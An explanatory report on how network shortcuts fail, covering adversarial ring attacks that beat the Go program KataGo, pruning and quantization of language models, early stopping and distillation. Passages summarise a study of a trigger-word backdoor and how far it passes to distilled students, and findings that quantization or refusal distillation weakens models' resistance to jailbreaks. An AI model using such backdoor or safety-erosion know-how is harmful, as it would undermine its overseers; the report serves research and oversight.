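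KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at more than 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring. A longer search helps only a little, probably because it uses the same network to evaluate positions. A low policy prior, which some players suspected in AlphaGo's fourth-game loss, isn't needed to explain this failure.

The adversary plays ordinary Go badly enough that human amateurs beat it, but its method also works for people. Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert among the researchers, learned it from the game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on an online server, without computer help. He even won after giving the program a nine-stone head start. By contrast, the top professional Shin Jin-seo had a two-stone head start when he became the first player to beat KataGo in an official game, in July 2026 (천, 2026, *'인류 대표' 신진서,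 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승*).

### Counting round a loop

The KataGo network that Wang and colleagues attacked is convolutional. A typical convolutional layer updates each point on the board using only that point and its eight neighbours, so information from farther away has to pass from neighbour to neighbour through many layers. In the forum discussion *Go has been un-solved*, David Wu, KataGo's developer, describes how such a network might count a group's liberties. At each stone, it would add the stone's own liberties to the count arriving from one side and pass the total to the other.

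This way of counting works for a chain of stones that has two ends or branches like a tree. On a ring, the count can come back to where it started, and the network then counts the same liberties again. It might count twelve liberties for a ring that has six, so the ring would seem to win a race against an inner group with eight.

Wu had already given KataGo a way to combine information from the whole board in a single layer, as he explains in Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*. The network can use this to account for distant fights and who is ahead, but a summary of the whole board may not show how the stones of one group connect.

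Several observations fit Wu's explanation. When he edited positions to break the ring but kept the inner group surrounded, KataGo no longer misjudged them. Three other programs with convolutional networks, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo, also badly misjudged rings in his test positions. Wang and colleagues compared KataGo's internal activity on two positions that differed by one stone, with a complete ring in only one. A few parts of the network's 26th layer responded very differently, and training on ring positions changed the same parts. This evidence shows that the ring matters, but it doesn't show that the network counts liberties around it.

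Wu was more than 70% confident that his explanation was broadly right. The explanation also depends on such rings being rare. He estimated that large rings whose survival is in doubt occur in fewer than 0.1% of games, so a network gains very little from learning a more complicated method that handles them. He wrote that it "could go either way" whether a transformer, a network that doesn't rely on convolution, would do better.

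### Replacing the convolutions

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this by building a Go program around a vision transformer, in which each layer can directly combine information from distant parts of the board. They trained it through self-play, much as Wu had trained KataGo. They estimated that with 32,768 visits per move it played at the level of top humans, and it won two of three games against professionals.

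This program also failed to handle rings, which suggests that convolution is not the only cause. At 65,536 visits, it lost 78% of its games to an adversary that the researchers had retrained against it. At 512 visits, it lost 2.5% of its games to the original adversary, which had never trained against it. It misjudged rings even on an 11-by-11 board.

A network can therefore have this weakness without convolutions. Wu may still be right about how convolutional networks count liberties, since a transformer could learn a different faulty method from similar games. The rarity of rings in those games remains a plausible cause of both failures. Tseng and colleagues also suspect self-play, because a program that only plays a copy of itself may never meet an opponent that exploits its weaknesses. They couldn't rule out that a transformer much deeper than their 16-layer one would avoid the problem.

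Mixing the two designs gave a more encouraging result. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) built ResTNet, which alternates convolutional and transformer blocks. They trained it and a purely convolutional network on the same million games by strong human players. Each network then played 720 games against Wang and colleagues' adversary, starting from 24 positions that already contained a ring. The convolutional network lost 70% of its games and ResTNet lost 24%.

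Both networks had the same training games and starting positions, so the transformer blocks probably explain most of the difference. However, Ju and colleagues used only the original adversary, and the vision transformer also did well against it before Tseng and colleagues retrained the adversary. The loss rates in the two experiments aren't directly comparable, because ResTNet's games began with the ring already in place. ResTNet also learned from human games, so the experiment can't show whether the same design would learn to handle rings through self-play.

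The KataGo project released transformer networks in 2026. AI Sensei's *Transformers are here* reports that they give much stronger analysis at nearly the same speed, with fewer misreadings in complicated fights. Better ordinary play is weak evidence about how they handle rings, since KataGo was already far stronger than any human when the first ring attack beat it. A proper test would need an adversary trained against the new networks.

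### Training on rings

A more direct remedy is to train the network on more rings. In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions based on the attack, and later raised the share of specially chosen positions to a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023, the original adversary won 119 of 2,050 games against KataGo playing without search. But after Wang and colleagues retrained the adversary, it used a slightly different kind of ring to win 47% of its games against the same network at 4,096 visits.

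Tseng and colleagues then repeated this exchange for nine rounds. In each round, they trained KataGo against the latest adversary and then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. They also trained a fresh adversary against the final network, starting from an early version of the adversary that had not yet learned to use rings, and it still learned a ring attack.

The table shows how often the adversaries won. The 27% figure comes from *Beyond the Board* (2024), a summary of the research, and the others come from the two papers.

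| KataGo network | Adversary | KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, no training on rings | Original | 4,096 | 97% |
| December 2023, trained on ring positions | Retrained | 4,096 | 65% |
| Same network | Same adversary | 65,536 | 27% |
| Same network | Gift attack, without rings | 512 | 91% |
| May 2024, trained on more such positions | Retrained again | 65,536 | 56% |
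| After nine rounds of training | Ninth-round adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
| Same network | Fresh adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Same network | Same fresh adversary | 4,096 | 4% |

At 65,536 visits, the network from May 2024 lost more often than the one from December 2023, but it faced a different adversary. Loss rates depend on the strength of both the attack and the defence, so a low rate may only mean that nobody has yet found a better attack. Over the nine rounds, training the adversaries took 18 times as much computation as training KataGo to resist them.

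In the gift attack, KataGo gives up two stones for no benefit and then needs to capture one back. A rule against repeating a board position forbids the recapture, and one of the adversary's dead groups comes back to life. KataGo had trained with this rule, and its network receives a marker for every move the rule forbids. *Adversarial policies in Go*, a website about the research, calls the gift inexplicable. Wu's account of rings would not have given anyone a reason to look for this attack.

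### How far the explanation reaches

In the Go Magic interview, Wu gives a broader explanation that doesn't depend on convolution. Networks learn rules of thumb that suit ordinary groups and then apply them to rare shapes. One such rule is that an eye is usually false if the opponent controls at least two of the four points diagonal to it. The owner may have to fill in a false eye to save part of the group. In a looped group called a two-headed dragon, both eyes look false by this rule. But each part of the group touches both eyes, so the opponent can't capture either part.

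The false-eye rule would make a network rate a living ring as dead, while counting liberties twice would make it rate a dying ring as safe. Someone who expected networks to misjudge rings would still have to test which of these errors a particular network makes.

People knew about part of this failure class before the attack. luigi's *Ars Technica article about go* quotes Wu as saying that Go programs of this type had been found to misjudge two-headed dragons a few years earlier. Players had found that weakness by testing programs, and Wu worked out his explanation of the ring attack only afterwards. Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had used rings to beat KataGo before they did.

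Wu says that added examples have since corrected the vast majority of the positions KataGo used to misjudge, but he knows of no reliable general cure. Fights between groups differ in how many liberties the groups have, whether they share them, and how large their eyes are, and some involve three or four groups. Training can't cover every combination, so a large enough ring in an unfamiliar combination can still cause an error. Networks seem to need many examples of each variation, whereas people usually understand the idea after a few.

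The design does support some narrower predictions. KataGo's *Extra Networks* says that one very small network has too few layers to process the whole board at once, so it may be especially weak in fights between very large groups. If each of its six blocks contains two convolutional layers, as in the standard design, information can travel only about 12 points across a board 19 points wide. This limit doesn't explain the ring attack on KataGo's main networks, whose dozens of blocks can easily pass information across the whole board.

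An overseer who knows only that a network replaces reading can expect blind spots, probably in positions that were rare in training. But Go has about 10^172 possible positions, and almost all of them are missing from any training set, so the overseer could not have singled out rings from rarity alone. Repairing the program's play in the known ring positions did not reveal the gift attack either.

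## Pruning and quantizing the weights of a network

Engineers often shrink a network after training to save memory or make it run faster. Weight pruning sets some weights to zero, and quantization stores each weight with fewer bits. Both are global shortcuts, so there is no trigger that identifies the inputs they harm. The reference computation is the original network, and the justifying assumption is that the lost weights and digits hardly matter for the inputs people will use. Rare inputs, like rings in Go, are an obvious place to look for exceptions.

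### Choosing what to remove or round

A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight and adds up the results. Magnitude pruning deletes the weights closest to zero, which makes sense if the inputs are of similar size. In large language models, however, a few inputs are about 100 times as large as the rest. Suppose a neuron has a weight of 0.1 on an input that is usually about 20, and 0.5 on an input that is usually about 1. Magnitude pruning deletes the first weight, even though it contributes 2 to the sum and the second contributes only 0.5.

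*A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method called Wanda that avoids this mistake. Wanda scores each weight by multiplying its size by the typical size of its input, then deletes the lowest-scoring weights of each neuron. To measure the inputs, it runs the model on 128 passages of calibration text from C4, a large collection of web pages.

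Frantar and Alistarh's *SparseGPT* (2023) describes a slower method that also adjusts the remaining weights to make up for the deleted ones. Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues' *GPTQ* (2022) describes a method that makes similar adjustments when it rounds weights to 3 or 4 bits, which allow only 8 or 16 values per weight.

In a simplified example of this adjustment, a neuron has weights of 0.34 and 0.24, both inputs are usually 1, and the weights must be rounded to multiples of 0.1. When both inputs are 1, the exact output is 0.58, but rounding each weight separately gives 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5. GPTQ rounds the first weight to 0.3 and adds the missing 0.04 to the second, which becomes 0.28 and rounds to 0.3. This gives an output of 0.6, which is much closer. But if the first input is 0, the output should be 0.24, and the adjusted weight gives 0.3, which is worse than the 0.2 from simple rounding.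 The adjustment helps only when the inputs vary together as they did in the calibration text.

Sun and colleagues removed half the weights of LLaMA-7B, a model with 7 billion weights. Its average accuracy on seven tasks fell from 60% to 47% with magnitude pruning, 54% with Wanda and 55% with SparseGPT. With Wanda, the 65-billion-weight version lost only 0.3 percentage points.

Deleting weights doesn't necessarily make a model much faster. *UniComp* (von Rad, Cao and Geiger, 2026) found that a model with half its weights set to zero ran only 2% faster, because the hardware still multiplied by the zeros. The model ran about 70% faster when two in every four consecutive weights were zero, a pattern the hardware could use, but this pattern did more damage. Quantizing the same model with GPTQ cut its size from 15 to 5.4 gigabytes.

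Wanda uses calibration text to choose which weights to delete. If that text consists of ordinary web pages, Wanda may delete weights that matter for mathematics but not for those pages. The lost abilities might therefore depend on the method and its calibration text, and differ from those lost by deleting weights at random.

### Losses that an average hides

In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) tested whether compression harms some images more than others. For each level of pruning, they trained 30 networks to sort ImageNet pictures into 1,000 classes and compared them with 30 unpruned networks. They looked for classes whose accuracy changed by significantly more or less than the average. They called an image a pruning-identified exemplar if the pruned networks' most common label for it differed from the unpruned networks' most common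 label.

| Version of the network | Average accuracy | Classes with an unusual change | Images with a changed label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.7% | – | – |
| 30% of weights removed | 76.5% | 68 | 1,819 |
| 50% removed | 75.9% | 170 | 2,193 |
| 90% removed | 72.6% | 637 | 5,136 |
| 16-bit weights | 76.7% | 58 | 2,019 |
| 8-bit weights and arithmetic | 76.5% | 119 | 2,093 |

The smallest numbers in the table mean little, because at the significance level Hooker and colleagues used, about 50 of the 1,000 classes would show an unusual change by chance. Rounding to 16 bits barely alters a network, so most of the 2,019 changed labels in that row probably reflect ordinary differences between separately trained networks. Heavy pruning has a far larger effect. At 90% pruning, average accuracy fell by only four points, but most classes did notably better or worse than that average, and those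 that did worse lost more than the others gained.

Unpruned networks classified only 40% of the affected images correctly, compared with 77% of all test images. When 85 people examined a sample, they judged that 44% of the affected images required a fine distinction, such as one between two kinds of crab, compared with 9% of the others. They also found that 20% of the affected images had a wrong or inadequate label, compared with 9% of the others, so changed answers were not always worse.

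This method finds affected images without using the right answers, but it requires many trained networks and runs the original ones on every image. An overseer could use it to choose images for people to check, but not to predict the failures from the pruning rule.

Khalid, Saleem and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of rarity more directly in *Understanding the Impact of Model Pruning on Long-Tail Forgetting and Explanation Reliability*. They trained two network designs on chest X-rays and photographs of skin lesions, and pruned them with four methods, including random deletion. In the X-ray collection, the most common label had 507 times as many training images as the rarest. With every method, the networks generally lost the ability to recognise rare conditions before common ones.

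How much they lost did depend on the method. SNIP, which keeps the weights that most affect the training error, did best overall. But Khalid and colleagues trained the networks further after pruning with SNIP and not after magnitude or random pruning, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of which weights were kept. They also examined heat maps that are supposed to show which part of an image led to a diagnosis. The pruning method largely determined how reliable these maps remained, while the rarity of the condition had no consistent effect.

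### Seven kinds of damage, one order of loss

Wang and Bagci (2026), in *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression and perturbation*, tested whether the compression method determines which abilities a language model loses first. They damaged eight models, ranging from 1.5 to 32 billion weights, in seven ways. Four were random: adding noise to the weights, setting weights to zero, switching off neurons and removing whole layers. The other three were the compression methods Wanda, SparseGPT and GPTQ.

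Wang and Bagci gave each model 16 tasks with short answers, such as adding numbers, naming capital cities, copying a nonsense word and answering science questions. The model had to answer in four formats: choosing from a list, writing the answer alone, writing it inside a JSON template (JSON is a format that programs use to exchange data), and writing it twice. For the main tests, they recorded their predictions and the pass marks in advance.

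They corrected every score for guessing. If a question has four options, guessing gets 25% right. A model that falls from 85% to 55% has therefore gone from 60 points above chance to 30, and keeps half its score. They then fitted this formula:

remaining score = exp(−n × h)

Here h is the strength of the damage, which is the same for every task, and n is the fragility of the task in a given format. At h = 0.5, a task with n = 0.5 keeps 78% of its score and a task with n = 3 keeps 22%. At h = 1, they keep 61% and 5%. More damage lowers both percentages, but the more fragile task always keeps less of its score.

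When Wang and Bagci fitted the formula separately to each model and kind of damage, it explained 70–95% of the variation. Each fit had its own values of n, so they needed a separate test of whether different kinds of damage hit the same tasks first. They compared the fragility of the tasks between fits, using a correlation that is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for unrelated patterns. Within a model, the median correlation between two kinds of random damage was 0.90. Between random damage and compression it was 0.875, above the pass mark of 0.7. When they left out the three sturdiest tasks and the most fragile one, the correlation with compression was still 0.73.

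Wanda and SparseGPT are designed to delete the weights that matter least for web text, yet the models lost their abilities in nearly the same order as when weights were deleted at random. Careful selection lets engineers remove many more weights before the model fails. But when the answers are short, studying the tasks and the undamaged model reveals more about what will fail first than studying the pruning code.

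### What makes a task fragile

Wang and Bagci found three properties that predict the order in which tasks fail. One is the answer margin, or how much more probable the undamaged model makes the correct answer than the most probable wrong one. Tasks with small margins failed earlier in every model, and the margin explained a median of 63% of the variation in fragility between tasks. The model's original accuracy was a weaker predictor in most models, so the pattern is not only that hard tasks fail first.

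This happens because damage shifts the margin of each question by a random amount, and the answer changes if the shift wipes out the margin. The chance that an answer survives then depends only on the ratio of its margin to the typical shift. For the exponential formula to hold as well, n must be proportional to the margin raised to some negative power. In the data this power was close to −2, so halving the margin would quadruple n. A task that kept 78% of its score would then keep only 37% under the same damage. Wang and Bagci worked out this explanation after seeing the data, so it still needs an independent test.

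Earlier work on images fits this account. *Pruning has a disparate impact on model accuracy* (Tran, Fioretto and colleagues, 2022) reports that pruning did more harm to groups of faces closer to the boundary between two classes. Tasks with more steps also tend to be more fragile. In all 20 comparisons by Wang and Bagci, arithmetic became more fragile with each extra number to add. *Quantization Meets Reasoning* (2025) reports that, on a set of competition mathematics problems, quantization had little effect at the two easiest levels but could lower scores by 6–10 points or more at the hardest.

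How common an answer is also predicts whether the model retains the fact. Wang and Bagci counted how often each answer appeared in a public collection of training text. Among facts that the undamaged model knew, those with rare answers disappeared first under all seven kinds of damage. The correlation between frequency and survival was 0.42 for capital cities and 0.38 for science questions, but 0.08 for codes that the model only had to look up in the question. When a damaged model named the wrong capital, it usually named a more common one.

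The answer format also had a large effect on n. When the damage was random, n was typically 1.5 times as large for writing the answer alone as for choosing it from a list, 2.5 times as large for JSON and 8 times as large for writing the answer twice. Most of the errors in the last format came from the template, since in 69% of those cases the model still gave the right answer when asked to write it once. A company that checks only whether a reply fits its template could therefore conclude that a compressed model has lost knowledge it still has.

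### Forecasting the damage

Researchers can use these results to forecast accuracy as well as order. Wang and Bagci measured each compressed model on four tasks to estimate h, then predicted its accuracy on the other 12. For example, if a task with n = 1 keeps 60% of its score, h is about 0.51, and a task with n = 2 should keep 36%. If the second task has four options and the original model scored 85%, the predicted accuracy is 25 + 0.36 × 60, or about 47%.

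The table shows the typical error for different sources of n, where 0.10 means 10 percentage points of accuracy.

| Source of the fragility values | Wanda | SparseGPT | GPTQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random damage to the same model | 0.118 | 0.118 | 0.110 |
| Random damage to other families of models | 0.117 | 0.125 | 0.117 |
| Answer margins, with format effects from other models | 0.133 | 0.142 | 0.140 |
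| Format effects alone | 0.173 | 0.175 | 0.171 |
| Same loss assumed for every task | 0.200 | 0.213 | 0.209 |

The forecast therefore had an error of 0.11–0.12, compared with 0.20–0.21 for assuming a uniform loss. It missed Wang and Bagci's target of 0.10, but two runs of the same random damage also differed by about 0.12. The third row is especially useful to an overseer because it doesn't require damaging the model on purpose. Random damage gives more detail, however. The facts that survived it tended to survive compression too, with correlations of 0.58–0.71, while the frequency of the answer had a correlation of only 0.23–0.37 with surviving compression.

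Other predictions failed more seriously. Wang and Bagci expected each compression method to produce a similar order of losses in different models. The correlation between models was 0.92 for Wanda and 0.93 for SparseGPT, but only 0.095 for GPTQ. This is puzzling because GPTQ's order did correlate with the order from random damage within each model (0.53–0.90), and the random-damage order was similar across models. Noise may partly explain this, since the GPTQ figure comes from six pairs of models with only three or four settings each. Until someone repeats the test with more models, an overseer shouldn't assume that the order of losses in one GPTQ model will hold in another.

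The order also broke down for long answers. Wang and Bagci gave four models tasks in step-by-step reasoning, programming, following instructions and calling software functions. They predicted that at least 12 of the 16 combinations of model and task would keep roughly the same place in the order under random noise and under Wanda, but only 10 did. Step-by-step reasoning became more fragile under Wanda in three of the four models. People increasingly use language models for these kinds of tasks, so this seriously limits the result.

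Nothing they tried could reveal lost content without an answer key. They tested three signals: the rate of template errors, the model's ability to predict a fixed text, and how far its probabilities had moved from those of the original. They fitted each signal to seven models and used it to predict the losses of the eighth. The best signal, template errors, explained 38% of the variation, and the other two did worse than guessing the average loss.

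A compressed model's confidence is not a reliable warning of error either. Wu, Semenova and colleagues (2026), in *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression*, looked at questions that a model answered correctly before compression and incorrectly afterwards. Under mild and moderate compression, the model's median confidence in its new wrong answers was still about 0.4 to 0.6.

### Disputes over what fails first

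Studies differ on which abilities compression damages first. Von Rad and colleagues found that models keep their knowledge but lose multi-step reasoning, while another study cited by Wang and Bagci found that factual recall fails early. Part of the disagreement comes from scoring. Wang and Bagci recalculated 13 published rankings, correcting for guessing or comparing tasks in the same answer format. In nine of them, the difference between tasks shrank, vanished or reversed.

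Correcting for guessing also changes the results of von Rad and colleagues. After half the weights of one 8-billion-weight model were removed with Wanda, the model kept 66% of its original score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, but only 25% of its original score on the word problems of GSM8K. Guessing gets 25% of the questions right on MMLU and almost none on GSM8K. After the correction, the model kept 43% of its MMLU score, so reasoning still suffered more, but the gap shrinks from 41 points to 18.

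Wu and colleagues' results seem to contradict the finding about rare answers. They tested 11 compression methods on three models and found that accuracy fell proportionally more on questions about famous people and things than on questions about obscure ones. Wang and Bagci point out that this study grouped questions by how famous the subject was, not by how common the answer was. In questions about capital cities, how often the capital was mentioned predicted whether correct answers survived compression, even among countries mentioned equally often. How often the country was mentioned had no clear effect of its own.

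Lucky guesses may also distort the comparison. Suppose a model answers 10% of questions about obscure people correctly, but 8 of those 10 percentage points come from guessing a common occupation such as "politician". If compression erases every fact the model stored about these people, it still scores 8% and appears to have kept 80% of its ability. Its score on famous people might fall from 50% to 35%, so it appears to have kept only 70% of its ability there, even though it retains most of the facts. Wang and Bagci did not check this explanation against the data from Wu and colleagues.

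### Losses that depend on the method

Some losses depend on how engineers compress the model. When Von Rad and colleagues replaced the usual web text with calibration text built from mathematics and science questions, one pruned model's score on GSM8K rose from 37% to 55%, compared with 77% before pruning. In this case, the loss could therefore be anticipated from the design of the pruning method. The result may also help explain why step-by-step reasoning moved in the order that Wang and Bagci measured, since they used web text. However, the new calibration text included GSM8K problems, so part of the gain may come from its similarity to the test. The same change made no significant difference to quantized models.

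Quantization can also make a model less safe. Von Rad and colleagues measured how well models resisted misuse without refusing harmless requests. After GPTQ quantized their weights to 4 bits, two models kept 84% and 87% of their original safety scores, compared with 98% and 93% after AWQ, another 4-bit method. Across 17 combinations of model and method, how much safety a model kept was almost uncorrelated with how much ability it kept. An overseer therefore can't infer from good scores on ability tests that a compressed model still refuses what it used to refuse.

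Changes in bias can cancel out in an average. When Wu and colleagues rounded one model's weights to 3 bits, its overall score hardly changed, but its preference for stereotyped answers rose by about 6 points in sentences about men and fell by about 4 in sentences about women.

The location of the damage can also matter. Wang and Bagci removed consecutive layers near the end of the network instead of random ones. In the only three models where they could measure the resulting order, its correlation with the order under random noise was about 0.5 in two and close to zero in the third. Damage spread across the whole network, as in most compression, seems to produce the common order more reliably than damage concentrated in one place.

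### Rounding errors in looped models

A looped model runs the same block of weights repeatedly on an internal state before it answers. Kolawole, Jim and colleagues (2026) tested 33 models in *A Tilted Bowl Is Not a Slippery Slope* and found that a rounding error in the block usually does not build up with every loop. Earlier studies had blamed such a buildup for the sudden failures of quantized looped models.

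Suppose each loop halves a number and adds 5. Whatever the starting number, the result settles at 10. If rounding changes the 5 to 5.1, the result settles at 10.2 instead. The error would grow without limit only if the loop didn't pull the number back, for example if each loop just added 5.

Most of the models behaved like the halving example. Their quantized versions did not fall further behind the originals when they ran for longer, and the ones that failed had settled in the wrong place. This suggested that a few accurate loops at the end should pull the state back. The language model Huginn solved 42% of GSM8K problems with its original weights and 3% with 3-bit weights. It solved 40% when only the second half of its loops used the original weights. In the main experiments, 16 final loops with 8-bit weights raised the typical failed model from 5% to 95% of its original accuracy.

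Kolawole and colleagues could also predict which models would fail. They added a little noise to a model's weights and measured how far one loop then moved the settled state, using 256 inputs without answers. To predict how much rounding error the model could tolerate, they divided a constant fitted across models by this sensitivity. The typical prediction was off by a factor of 1.5. As with answer margins, failure depends on the size of the disturbance relative to the room for error.

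Two kinds of model were exceptions. Ouro, a looped language model, loses accuracy when it runs for more loops than in training, even with its original weights, and running the final loops at full precision did not reliably repair it. In an image generator whose loop never settles, the error built up with every step, as expected from the simple argument. An overseer therefore needs to know whether a loop settles before predicting how rounding will affect it. A loop can also settle on the wrong state. One quantized language model did this and still passed the standard check for convergence by a wider margin than the original.

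## Early stopping of training, and distillation

Pruning and quantization shrink a network after training, but engineers can also save work during training by stopping it early or by using distillation, which trains a small model (the student) on the outputs of a larger one (the teacher). Both shortcuts tend to lose whatever contributes little to the error that training reduces.

### What an early stop leaves out

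Engineers usually hold back some examples, called a validation set, and stop training when the average error on them stops falling. Stopping then, instead of training to the end, assumes that anything the model would learn later is mostly noise.

For a simple model, one can calculate what early stopping leaves out. Suppose an energy company predicts how far each household's bill is above or below average. The model multiplies each input, such as the size of the house, by a weight and adds up the results. Every weight w starts at zero, and full training would bring it to w*.

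Call the average squared value of an input its strength, λ. If the inputs are uncorrelated, half the average squared error changes with w at a rate of −λ(w* − w). A training step of size η therefore adds ηλ(w* − w) to the weight, which leaves a fraction 1 − ηλ of the gap. After t steps, the model has learned

1 − (1 − ηλ)^t

of the weight's final value. If the inputs are correlated, the formula holds for certain combinations of them, called directions.

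After t = 50 steps at a learning rate of η = 0.1, the model has learned 99.5% of the weight for an input of strength 1, but only about 5% for an input of strength 0.01. The weaker input needs about 5,300 steps to reach 99.5%.

House size might have a strength of 1. Suppose the households live in 100 equal-sized districts, and each district has its own input, which is 1 for households there and 0 for all others. Each district input has a strength of 0.01. The company has data on 1,000 households, ten per district. Poor insulation adds 1,000 euros to every bill in one district, and the other districts have no effect on bills. Bills also vary by about 500 euros for reasons the data don't include.

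A fully trained model estimates each district's effect from ten households, so its estimates are typically off by 500/√10, or about 160 euros. The average validation error should be lowest after about 340 steps, when the model has learned 29% of each district's weight. Stopping there cuts the typical error in the district weight from 160 to 45 euros in the 99 ordinary districts. But in the badly insulated district, the model adds about 290 euros instead of 1,000, so its predictions there are about 710 euros too low.

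An overseer could work out from the inputs, the step size and the stopping time that the model has learned only 29% of any district effect. The overseer could then list every place where this failure could occur, but would also need the bills to find the district where it matters. A district with no households in the data has a strength of zero, so training never changes its weight. *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks* (2017) describes such directions as frozen. Longer training wouldn't help there, so early stopping isn't the cause.

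### Rare examples and wrong labels

Deep networks follow this pattern only roughly. *Compressive Sensing* (2026) covers deep linear networks, which multiply the input by several layers of weights in a row. Extra depth separates the directions more sharply in time, so stopping early can leave out the weak ones almost completely. But *On the Benefits of Large Learning Rates for Kernel Methods* (2022) shows that large steps can reverse the order. With η = 1.9, each step overshoots in a direction of strength 1 and leaves 90% of the gap, but leaves only 5% in a direction of strength 0.5. In ordinary deep networks, the directions and their strengths also change as the weights do, so nobody can list them from the data before training.

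The more general prediction that networks learn rare cases late does carry over, but networks also learn wrong labels late. An unusual photo of a horse and an ordinary one labelled "donkey" both conflict with what the network has learned from other photos. To fit either, it has to learn something that helps with few other examples. Stopping early keeps the network from memorising the wrong label, but it may also prevent it from learning to recognise the unusual horse.

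In *A Tale Of Two Long Tails*, D'souza, Nussbaum and colleagues (2021) built sets of small photos in which 20% were unusual and another 20% had random labels. During training, they ranked the photos by the probability the network gave to each photo's label. The unusual and randomly labeled photos overlapped near the bottom of the ranking, and the overlap grew as training went on, so stopping later would not have separated them.

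Adding randomly cropped and flipped versions of the photos separated the unusual photos from the mislabelled ones. The unusual photos rose in the ranking, while the mislabelled ones stayed near the bottom until late in training, when the network began to memorise them. The separation was clearest when the researchers altered only the lowest-ranked 20% of photos.

### How a student copies a teacher

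A teacher gives a probability to every possible output, such as every token that could come next. In the standard method, the student learns by minimising

−Σ pⱼ log qⱼ

where pⱼ is the teacher's probability for output j and qⱼ is the student's. The loss is smallest when the two sets of probabilities are equal.

This loss gives little weight to unlikely outputs. Suppose the teacher gives three answers probabilities of 90%, 9.9% and 0.1%. A student that gives the last answer only 0.01% and adds the difference to the first raises the loss by 0.0014. A student that moves ten percentage points from the first answer to the second raises it by 0.037, 26 times as much. Developers can flatten both sets of probabilities before comparing them, which gives unlikely outputs more weight.

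Most developers who distil reasoning can't use this loss, because commercial models often hide their probabilities and different models divide text into different tokens. According to *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase, 2026), developers usually have the teacher write out solutions, keep those with the right final answer, and train the student to give that text a high probability. With enough samples, this pushes the student towards producing each solution as often as it appears among those kept. But anything that never appears in the samples has no effect on the loss.

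A student network can fail to copy its teacher closely even when the two have the same design. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues, 2021) reports that student and teacher agreed on over 99% of test images when both were small networks that read handwritten digits. Agreement was far lower for larger networks that sorted photos into 100 classes, even with extra images. Since the student was the same size as its teacher, it had enough capacity to match it, and Stanton and colleagues concluded that training often fails to find the weights that would do so.

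A student that disagrees with its teacher is not always wrong. In the same experiment, adding images made the student agree with its teacher more often but lowered its accuracy, because the student had been more accurate than the teacher. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports only a weak correlation between agreement and performance in language models. An overseer therefore can't use the rate of agreement to measure a student's quality.

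### Behaviour missing from the samples

Suppose a teacher model shows some behaviour, such as warning about a rare drug interaction, on one prompt in 10,000. The chance that the behaviour never appears in 10,000 random samples is (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000, or about 37%. With 30,000 samples, the chance falls to about 5%, but the expected three examples would still have very little effect on the loss.

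Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, tested a behaviour that the samples were unlikely to contain. They trained two teachers to refuse any prompt with a trigger, the words "name", "difference" and "many" scattered through it. They then distilled them into four students without any examples of the triggered refusals.

| What the student learned from | Average refusals when the trigger was present |
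|---|---|
| Nothing (before distillation) | 0.8% |
| Teacher's text, lists of numbers | 1.1% |
| Teacher's text, ordinary answers | 1.1% |
| Teacher's probabilities, lists of numbers | 5.0% |
| Teacher's probabilities, ordinary answers | 57.5% |

The teachers refused 99–100% of these requests. The text did not pass this behavior on, which is expected from the method's design, since the text contained almost nothing to learn it from. The reason for the result in the last row is less obvious. The trigger words are common, so the teacher may have given a refusal a slightly higher probability whenever one appeared, even though it went on to answer normally. This trigger was also the most effective of the four that Mansurov and colleagues tried.

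The gap that keeps a planted backdoor out of the student can also keep out a useful safeguard. If the developers disclose the prompts they used, an overseer who knows that the student learned from sampled text can look for behaviours that those prompts rarely elicit.

### Errors copied from the teacher

A student also learns its teacher's mistakes. These lie outside the failure region, but they matter to an overseer because comparing the student with the teacher cannot reveal them. Keeping only the teacher's solutions that have the right final answer removes some errors, but it leaves faulty reasoning that happens to reach the right answer, and it doesn't work for questions without an answer key.

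*Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) describes an attempt to make three student models safer by training them on a teacher's refusals. All three became easier to trick into giving harmful answers. When the researchers used only simple refusals, two of the students became safer than before training, and the third still became less safe, but by a smaller amount. This suggests that the students had been learning flaws in the teacher's more complicated responses. Both versions of the training also made the students worse at mathematics.

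### Style without the ability behind it

After ChatGPT appeared, many developers trained open models on its answers and reported that they had nearly matched it. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) tested such models, with 1.5 to 13 billion weights. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the best models' answers at least as good as ChatGPT's. But the models scored no higher on tests of knowledge and programming than before the training, and more imitation data didn't help. Narrower training was more successful, and models trained on ChatGPT's answers to about 6,000 questions like those in one factual test came close to ChatGPT on that test.

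The quality of the answers initially surprised Gudibande and colleagues, but the loss plausibly explains it. Nearly every answer in the training data is confident and well organised, while a given fact may appear only once, so style behaves like a strong direction in the linear model and each fact like a weak one.

Small models trained on long reasoning also pick up the style first. Luo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Through the Valley*, trained nine models on mathematics solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model. After 8,000 examples, the share of the Qwen models' answers that contained reflection rose from under 5% to about 75%. Accuracy fell in every family of models. The score of one Gemma model with 1 billion weights fell to a quarter of its original value, and that of the largest model, with 14 billion, fell from 50% to 45%.

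More examples helped the larger models most. The 14-billion-weight model passed its original score after 16,000 examples, and the 1.5-billion-weight model did so after 32,000. The two smallest models were still below their original scores after 220,000. One fell from 14% to 11%, and the Gemma model fell from 24% to 15%.

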